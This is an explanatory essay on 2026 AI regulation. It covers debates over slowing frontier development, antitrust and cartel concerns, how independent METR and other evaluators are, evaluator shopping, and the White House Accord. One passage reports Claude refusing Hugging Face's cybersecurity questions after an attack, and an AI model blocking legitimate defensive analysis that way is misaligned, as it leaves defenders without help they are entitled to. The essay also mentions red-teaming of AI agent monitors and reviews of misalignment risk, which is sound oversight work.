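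Sacks thought the two companies' caution was at least partly self-interested. They could face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a serious cyberattack, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably, so he thought a slower pace was good business. If the companies slowed down on their own, they would earn goodwill for a later discussion of regulation. Making their preferred rules a condition of slowing down would look like blackmail.

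The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* gives a motive that Sacks's post leaves out. Companies must spend huge sums on training to compete at the frontier. If the leading companies slowed down together, each could spend less without fear that another would overtake it. The article compares the plan to the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which let industries form cartels under government supervision.

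It also notes that railroad cartels lobbied for a requirement to publish freight rates, which made it hard for members to offer secret discounts. Embedded evaluators could similarly reveal which AI company was breaking an agreement to slow down. But an agreement sincerely meant to improve safety needs verification just as much as a cartel does, so wanting evaluators is not evidence of either a safety motive or a collusive one.

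### How long would the queue be?

Sacks's most concrete objection is that pre-release approval could create queues. If an agency could test 24 models a year and developers submitted 30, six would remain untested at the end of the first year. Testing those six would take three months, so a model submitted then would wait that long before its own testing began. After two years the wait would be six months. Leading companies' own models would fill much of the queue. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

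A legislature could limit the damage by letting a developer release its model after a set deadline unless the agency objects. It could also require a full test only when a model is substantially more capable than those already approved. The second rule would help a company that is catching up, since the agency would already know the risks of models at that level.

Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though a sandwich shop there must follow many rules. He conceded that large chains find compliance easier. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and thousands of people are willing to try. His comparison with car makers is closer to AI. Kahn argues that regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated, and that most people want inspections anyway.

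The US government also had options in 2026 besides requiring approval before release and leaving release unrestricted. In early June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. That same month, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

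That episode weakens the idea that a power to block models naturally serves leading developers, since the government used it against one. It also shows why the wording of an approval law matters, because officials who can remove a model without a clear standard can either harm or protect an incumbent.

### Would slowing the leaders help their challengers?

Amodei generally answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that he tries to slow down the leaders and give smaller competitors an advantage. The economics of cartels partly supports him. When cartel members cut their output, companies outside the cartel can usually sell more at a higher price. Similarly, a pact that slowed only the leading AI developers would give everyone else time to catch up. Leaders who wanted to protect their position would need a rule that slowed their challengers too.

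Suppose two companies each need six months to develop a new model, and the challenger is five months behind. A law requires a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, adding about two and a half months to each round of development. If only the leader must wait, its lead falls to two and a half months after one round and disappears after two. If both must wait, the lead stays at five months. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

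Which case applies would depend on how the law defined a new frontier model. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers models that advance the frontier, and a law with that wording would not make followers wait unless they overtook the leader. In describing the legal wait, Amodei mentions frontier models with greatly improved capabilities. If a regulator measured improvement against the company's own previous model, a challenger that made a large jump would also have to wait.

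His principles as a whole are for companies at or near the frontier, so Sacks is right that they could bind some competitors who trail the leaders. There is a safety reason to include those competitors, because a model slightly behind the best one may be almost as dangerous. Such a rule could still preserve the leaders' advantage, even if nobody intended it to.

Small companies far from the frontier have less to fear. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objected to Part 2, arguing that rules aimed only at companies with "armies of lawyers" would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. His own company would be a customer or a distant competitor of the covered developers. He makes a better point about the regulator, observing that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it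 off. In his June essay, Amodei did ask for protections against favouritism, but he didn't specify any.

### Why approval is harder on open-weight models

The American Conservative suspects that open-weight models are the real target, because they may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. He also argues that such models only partly prevent a concentration of power, since training and running them still takes a lot of computing power.

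Even a neutral approval rule would treat open-weight and closed models differently. If a regulator discovers that a closed model is dangerous, the developer can switch it off or add safeguards, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Amodei's proposal to "reverse" unsafe releases would therefore do little for open-weight models, and a cautious regulator would demand stronger evidence before approving them. That stricter standard would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also give a competitive advantage to companies that keep their models closed.

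Refusing to approve a model would also harm safety in some ways. After the July attack, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's Claude models to analyse what the agents had done, because Claude's safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. According to The American Conservative, it used GLM, an open-weight model, instead. A regulator that considered only how attackers might misuse a model would overlook defenders who need it.

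Anthropic's requests about distillation would help incumbents more directly. The June framework would have developers report distillation attacks to a government agency, and in September Amodei called for measures against unauthorised distillation. His safety reason is that a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But a general power to stop distillation would also protect leading developers from cheaper competitors, whether or not the copied model was dangerous.

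### Liability as a substitute for approval

Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability. If approval gave them immunity, they would benefit greatly, because a company could release a harmful model and cite its approval as a defense when victims sued.

Amodei rejects this in Part 2, in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote that regulation should neither replace nor weaken existing liability, and that compliance alone should not protect a company. In his view, developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. This clearly answers Sacks, though it came eleven weeks after his post. Approval might still help a company in court, because a jury could take it as a sign that the company had been careful.

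Sacks also argues that the fear of lawsuits already gives developers enough reason to be careful. Amodei thinks liability is necessary but insufficient. A company can't lose more than it has, and Amodei has warned of a takeover of the internet causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would bankrupt almost any developer. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, it loses nothing more from further harm. A small laboratory would go bankrupt much sooner than Google, so liability gives it less reason to prevent the worst outcomes. This is an argument for applying the rules to dangerous challengers, even though exempting them would be better for competition.

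### Can one company slow down alone?

Anthropic has shown that, as Sacks said, a company can slow down without permission. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had forced the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. OpenAI had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July attack.

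Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese developers at six to twelve months at most. In the example above, a leader that adopted the 75-day wait by itself would lose its five-month lead in two rounds. After that, its waiting would no longer slow the frontier, because another company would be ahead. Sacks's advice depends on his claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly, which Google's releases that autumn make doubtful.

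Outsiders cannot easily measure how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company also kept releasing products in the weeks before its listing. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though an index was adding the stock at the same time.

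Still, Anthropic had disclosed a delay to investors in its October filing and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A company may thus be able to delay a release by a few weeks on its own, and possibly gain customers by doing so. Repeated delays of two or three months would be much harder to sustain while competitors kept going.

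### What antitrust law forbids

A company that decides on its own to slow down breaks no antitrust rule, but an agreement among competitors to slow down can. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explains, courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any harm. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the damage.

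If competing laboratories agreed to improve their models more slowly, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output under antitrust law. The firm warns that a safety argument would then probably not be a successful defense. The companies would face much less legal risk if they paid for joint safety research and each kept its own timetable.

Sacks's post is confused on this point. He told the two companies that they didn't need antitrust law suspended, then said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree with each other not to. The Sherman Act could forbid that agreement.

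In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason for agencies and courts not to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. Another recalls "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Most of the experts oppose a special exemption for AI companies but think official guidance would be useful.

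On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the complaint relies on public statements and cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance, and they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are false. Public support for a slower pace is weak evidence of an agreement, since each company could hold that opinion independently, but the plaintiffs also cite talks that OpenAI confirmed it was having with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

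### What government involvement changes

A law that requires every covered company to wait largely avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another. Competitors may also lobby for such a law together. In a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint efforts to obtain legislation. Antitrust law therefore can't stop companies from seeking a rule that harms their competitors, so the legislature has to provide the safeguards.

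Informal government approval offers much less protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that they were immune because federal officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to raise prices. If AI companies agreed to slow down, their agreement would not become legal merely because officials hosted the meeting.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies gives companies some protection, but not immunity. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that such guidance describes how the agencies will use their discretion. Courts may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue. In 2014 the agencies reassured companies that wanted to share technical information about cyberattacks. That is a useful precedent for reporting a dangerous flaw in a model, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on release dates or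 the speed of research.

Only Congress can create a true exemption, and the companies have described what they want differently. In September Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane said OpenAI needed no waiver for its current safety talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. But Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

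Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a much more limited bill that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an effort to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. Sharing this information would do little to restrict competition unless the companies also exchanged commercial plans.

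Antitrust officials from both parties were sceptical of anything broader. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

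Sacks's cartel argument is therefore much stronger against an exemption than against a legal speed limit. With an exemption, the leading companies could decide in private how fast to move and which safety standards a challenger had to meet. A statute would set the limit in public and could apply only to companies at the frontier. Voters and courts could also challenge it. Companies could still influence the text, but they would have to persuade legislators who also answer to other people.

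### Critics who want stronger rules

Some of Amodei's critics think his proposals would restrain Anthropic too little. Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing, but he observes that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and that testing matters only if someone can act on a bad result. He expects companies to find ways around a requirement to write risk assessments. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its own decisions. He also wants a better explanation of why Amodei believes a company can build much more powerful AI safely.

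The evidence most awkward for Anthropic is a draft federal bill that it shared with Congress, which leaked in the autumn. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the draft would override significant parts of state law, apparently including states' power to block dangerous models, and that it set an extremely high bar for the federal government to block one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi found the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

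Amodei answered Calvin at length and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In Part 2 he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. If Calvin read the draft correctly, the draft offered Congress something weaker. An approval power that officials can hardly ever use would not keep challengers out, so it would do little for the strategy Sacks describes. It could instead help the leading companies by making their releases appear controlled to the public while those companies released models much as before.

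## Who inspects the developers

Even a strict AI law can favour incumbents if the people who check compliance go easy on them. Dario Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development relies on embedded evaluators, and in September 2026 he named METR as an example of who could do the job. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. David Sacks publicly questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

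### How an inspector can be captured without a bribe

An AI evaluator could come to side with the companies it inspects without being bribed, as Olney expected the railroad commission to do. A developer may deny further access to an evaluator that embarrasses it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on two new laws about AI auditors, said evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). She wondered what they avoid saying to keep their contracts.

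The pressure is greater if the developer also pays. Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $2 million a year from a developer for five years, and a harsh review would raise the chance of losing all that income by 20 percentage points. The review then costs the evaluator $2 million on average. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared this arrangement to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

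Evaluators may also hope to work for a developer, and in a small field they often know its staff. The law professor James Kwak calls it "cultural capture" when regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or know socially. These regulators can still believe they are being objective.

An evaluator free of all these influences can still be wrong if the company controls what it sees. Anthropic supplied drafts of its own report, along with other material, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had to take many of the company's claims on trust, and acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review.

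Carpenter and Moss count something as capture only if the industry causes it deliberately. By that standard, a friendship that biases an evaluator's judgement is not capture. A company that chose an evaluator because of the friendship, or dropped one after a harsh report, would come much closer. The power to choose and dismiss evaluators therefore matters more to the capture argument than evaluators' friendships do.

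### METR's donors and friendships

METR is funded mainly by donations, with a small part of its income coming from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees to keep operating.

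METR does accept free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. The blogger SE Gyges, METR's most detailed critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this is payment in kind worth millions of dollars. No one can test a model without running it, so some free use is hard to object to. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, and a developer could withdraw that benefit.

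The ban on gifts from employees does not cover investors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a 2025 grant of $548,000 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested in that round, and METR lists his Schmidt Sciences among its donors. It is odd that METR must refuse $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic but may accept half a million dollars from one of the company's earliest backers. However, Tallinn's grant equals less than 1 percent of what METR raised in those six months of 2026.

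Gyges traces a longer chain of connections through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its main donors have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project before becoming independent in 2023. It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, which recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but says he can't prove it.

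If the $71 million includes the RAND grant, the grant is about a seventh of it. That is enough to matter to METR, but it would make METR lenient only if the donors wanted leniency and METR knew it. People who give to METR because they fear AI would presumably want it to find problems, even if they own shares in the developers.

The personal ties, which METR itself disclosed, are harder to dismiss. METR stated, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. El Destape adds that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR promises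 to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, but readers still can't tell from a disclosure how much to discount a favourable finding.

### The terms of METR's access

METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It has never claimed that these tests were audits.

METR now has much better terms, apparently after some argument. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR responded on 14 October by proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk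 assessment teams (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six evaluators may not share the company's work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but means fewer people can check the team's judgement.

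Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic has said it may expand those rights later. Until it does, a reassuring review from SecureBio deserves less weight than one from METR.

Anthropic compares the embedded team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't send its examiner away, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access and METR could only complain. Bank examination teams are also larger. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he welcomed the arrangement as a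 real step. METR has about 35 employees, according to the figure Gyges cites, while Anthropic has thousands.

Even generous access is of little use if staff are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

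### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, at least two of which criticised the company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied in part on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

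On 20 October METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. It questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. In March METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

On 5 November METR published a review of the August report's section on automated AI research. In a separate assessment, it used about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that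 many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said this work was separate from the embedded team's and had begun well before it.

These reviews count in METR's favour because a captured evaluator would have been less likely to publish them. How much they count depends on how much each finding hurt Anthropic. In October METR questioned the company's methods but accepted its conclusion. A company might even prefer that to constant praise, since an evaluator who sometimes criticises is more believable. The November estimate was awkward for a chief executive who was asking the industry to slow down. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. A harder test of METR's independence would come if it concluded that a model Anthropic wanted to sell was too dangerous to release.

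Published criticism also cannot reveal what a company withheld from its evaluator. Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates of the acceleration, which makes them harder for outside experts to check. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

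METR can reduce this problem by stating whether redactions affected its conclusions. It did so in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the conclusions.

Companies also choose which inspectors to admit. In September, three days before Amodei promised embedded evaluators, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. The company may have had good reasons, but the public record contains only the reviews that developers agreed to, so we can't infer from METR's honesty in those cases how a less welcome inspector would have fared.

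### Remedies for a dependent inspector

Each common remedy deals with a different source of dependence:

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it leaves | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors with legal powers | The company's ability to refuse or end access | Hopes of a later job in the industry, shortage of expertise | No |
| Assigned evaluators | The advantage of being lenient | Ties to the industry as a whole | No, Anthropic chose METR |
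| Ban on financial ties | Dependence on fees and shares | Dependence on access, friendships | Mostly, apart from free tokens and donors who are investors |
| Rotation | Friendships formed on the job | Friendships formed earlier | None announced |
| Publication rights | The company's ability to bury a finding | Evidence that the evaluator never saw | Yes, subject to redactions |

An inspector's legal right to enter matters more than whether it is a government body. The British institute is one, and Anthropic could still turn it down. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for private audits published in January, gives the main argument against leaving the work to the state, which is that governments would then need all the expertise, capacity and agility themselves (*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)). Anthropic has said that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluators' job, and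 could eventually replace them.

Legally requiring inspections may also change how they work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. This is a drawback, but a developer that does only the legal minimum must still give inspectors access.

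Financial ties are the easiest to prohibit, but evaluators disagree about them. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly. Apollo takes payment from companies it tests but requires staff with financial interests to step aside. METR refuses fees, which is safer for its independence, but few evaluators could raise $71 million from donors.

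Anthropic's other large evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that it named as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025 (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses, a strict test that Accenture would fail. An Accenture team that criticised Anthropic severely would put a much larger commercial relationship at risk. METR's ties look mild by comparison, and critics who concentrate on METR's friendships have paid too little attention to Accenture's position.

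Rotating staff would especially suit embedded teams, because Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR as they would with a colleague. But newcomers need time to learn how the company works, and METR couldn't often replace its six people at Anthropic because they are about a sixth of its staff.

### Anthropic's proposal against evaluator shopping

In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) warned that developers might look for "whichever evaluator(s) will ask the least of them", a practice it called evaluator shopping.

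Letting developers choose their evaluators distorts results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators score safety reports out of 100, and each is consistently a little harsh or a little lenient. If their biases are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the most lenient of the five will on average score a report about 12 points too high. A developer can identify that evaluator from earlier reviews and choose them every time, so the public keeps getting inflated scores.

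Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators by criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. An agency could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. In the example, random assignment reduces the average error to zero. An evaluator also no longer loses its next job for writing a harsh review, as long as the developer can't reject the agency's choice.

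The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment with private auditors of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Under the normal system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the test group, auditors were assigned to plants at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less.

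Some of that success won't carry over to AI. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is misaligned. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is hard to be sure test results apply much beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An agency that can't check whether an evaluator was right has to judge the evaluator's arguments instead. There are also very few evaluators, and a biosecurity group can't stand in for one that specialises in deceptive models.

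The framework would require each covered developer to "engage" at least one evaluator, which normally means that the developer chooses. Agencies could assign evaluators at random, but would not have to. Anthropic also suggests money from a common industry fund, disclosure of shareholdings, and cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a developer. Under another of its proposals, an agency could stop a developer from releasing further models if its evaluator was not independent enough, or had too little time or access. Choosing a friendly evaluator would then be a legal risk, which counts against the theory that Anthropic wants only a compliant inspector. But these are proposals for a law, and in October the company chose its evaluators itself.

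### The White House Accord and its December deadline

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The document is a single page, and the companies' commitments are voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints most of the wording. Each company agreed to:

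- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

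After meeting with the companies, the White House announced on 3 December that they have until 31 December 2026 to hire the external auditor (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

Each company selects its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or set a single testing method. None of the four commitments covers payment, so a company may pay its auditor directly, as Anthropic pays Accenture. That leaves open every route to evaluator shopping that Anthropic described in June, and a company could hire an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise.

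The Accord's board committees could have helped by appointing and paying the auditor, but they only oversee the work and receive the reports. In a listed American company, the law makes the board's audit committee, not the managers, responsible for appointing and paying the financial auditor. The Accord committees' first meeting is due by 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring, so in some companies the managers will probably have chosen the auditor before the committee meets.

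Amodei wrote in November that the Accord advocated steps similar to his own embedded evaluators. This is generous, because a company could satisfy the Accord with an auditor who visits once a year and has no right to publish anything. The government has not said it will check whether companies comply. President Trump set up a task force on AI days after the signing, but as of early October nothing gave it a role in enforcing the pledge (El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*).

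California may fill some of the gaps. In September, OpenAI endorsed bills on verification organisations and on a registry of AI auditors. Newsom then signed them and asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and set standards for audits.

The Accord binds only the companies that signed it, so for now it can't raise challengers' costs, but it could affect competition later. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the Accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law. If Congress did so, a challenger would have to pass audits that its largest competitors had designed around their own systems, and hire from a small pool of evaluators who already worked for those competitors.

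## How software vendors shaped anti-discrimination bills

There is more direct evidence of what companies wanted in the anti-discrimination bills of 2024 than in the safety laws, where outsiders have mostly had to infer which company asked for which change. Reporters obtained a draft law that Workday had circulated. The company sells software for managing staff and finances, including tools that help employers sort job applications. Laufer (2024) told state legislators in *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* that nearly one in four American job applications went through Workday's platform.

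### Workday's model bill

Workday marked its draft confidential but apparently shared it widely with state lawmakers and their aides, according to The Record's investigation *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*. Central parts of the draft closely resembled bills introduced in January and February 2024 in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

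The most disputed line defined which tools the bills covered. A tool counted only if a company had specifically developed and marketed it, or specifically modified it, to make an important decision about a person or to be "a controlling factor" in one. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1951* (2024) and the Illinois General Assembly's bill word this definition identically.

Workday lobbied fairly openly. Chandler Morse, a Workday executive, told Maryland lawmakers in October 2023 that the company was in "active" discussions in at least five state capitals. Senator James Maroney of Connecticut told The Record that he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft, and Representative Clyde Shavers of Washington said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill. In the press release announcing California's bill, Morse said Workday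 was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

However, matching text doesn't show who wrote it first. The phrase "controlling factor" was in an earlier California bill, AB 331, when a legislative committee analysed it in April 2023. Two months later, Workday's *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023) praised AB 331 for using that test. Workday may have suggested the phrase to California, or found it there and taken it to other states.

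Workday also said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, and the Illinois bill gives this some support. It would have required employers to send their assessments to the state within 60 days (LegiScan, *IL HB5116*, 2024). California's AB 331 had the same deadline, but its 2024 successor did not, so the Illinois sponsor may have copied the older bill. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a report from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, mentions that other states relied on California's texts.

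### How a clause can favour a vendor

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, half of them from people over 40. Its software scores every applicant, and a recruiter reads the 50 highest-scoring applications and chooses whom to interview. Those 50 include 10 older applicants and 40 younger ones, so 2 percent of older applicants reached the recruiter, compared with 8 percent of younger ones. The older group's rate is a quarter of the younger group's. American regulators use a rule of thumb in hiring cases that treats a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign.

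The vendor's lawyers would first ask whether the bill covers the tool. If the vendor marketed the score as a recommendation and the recruiter made the final choice, the lawyers could argue that the software was not a controlling factor, even though nobody read the other 950 applications. If they were right, the vendor and employer would not have to assess the software for bias, and the employer would not have to tell applicants about it, as some bills otherwise required.

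Workday defended the distinction by arguing that a fully automated tool can make more decisions, faster, and without human judgement. That is a sensible reason to regulate such tools more strictly, but a weak reason to exempt the rest. In *Washingtonians Deserve Better Than HB 1951*, Scherer (2024) told legislators that people often defer to software's recommendations even when they know nothing about its accuracy. The controlling-factor test was also much narrower than the employment law it was meant to supplement. As Scherer pointed out, that law forbids a decision if race or another protected characteristic was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed.

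New York City's law on hiring software has a similarly narrow test. Rice and colleagues cite a study of 391 employers there, which found that only 18 had posted the required audits and 13 had posted the required notices. The study can't show how many of the others broke the law and how many used software outside its scope, and applicants and regulators have the same difficulty.

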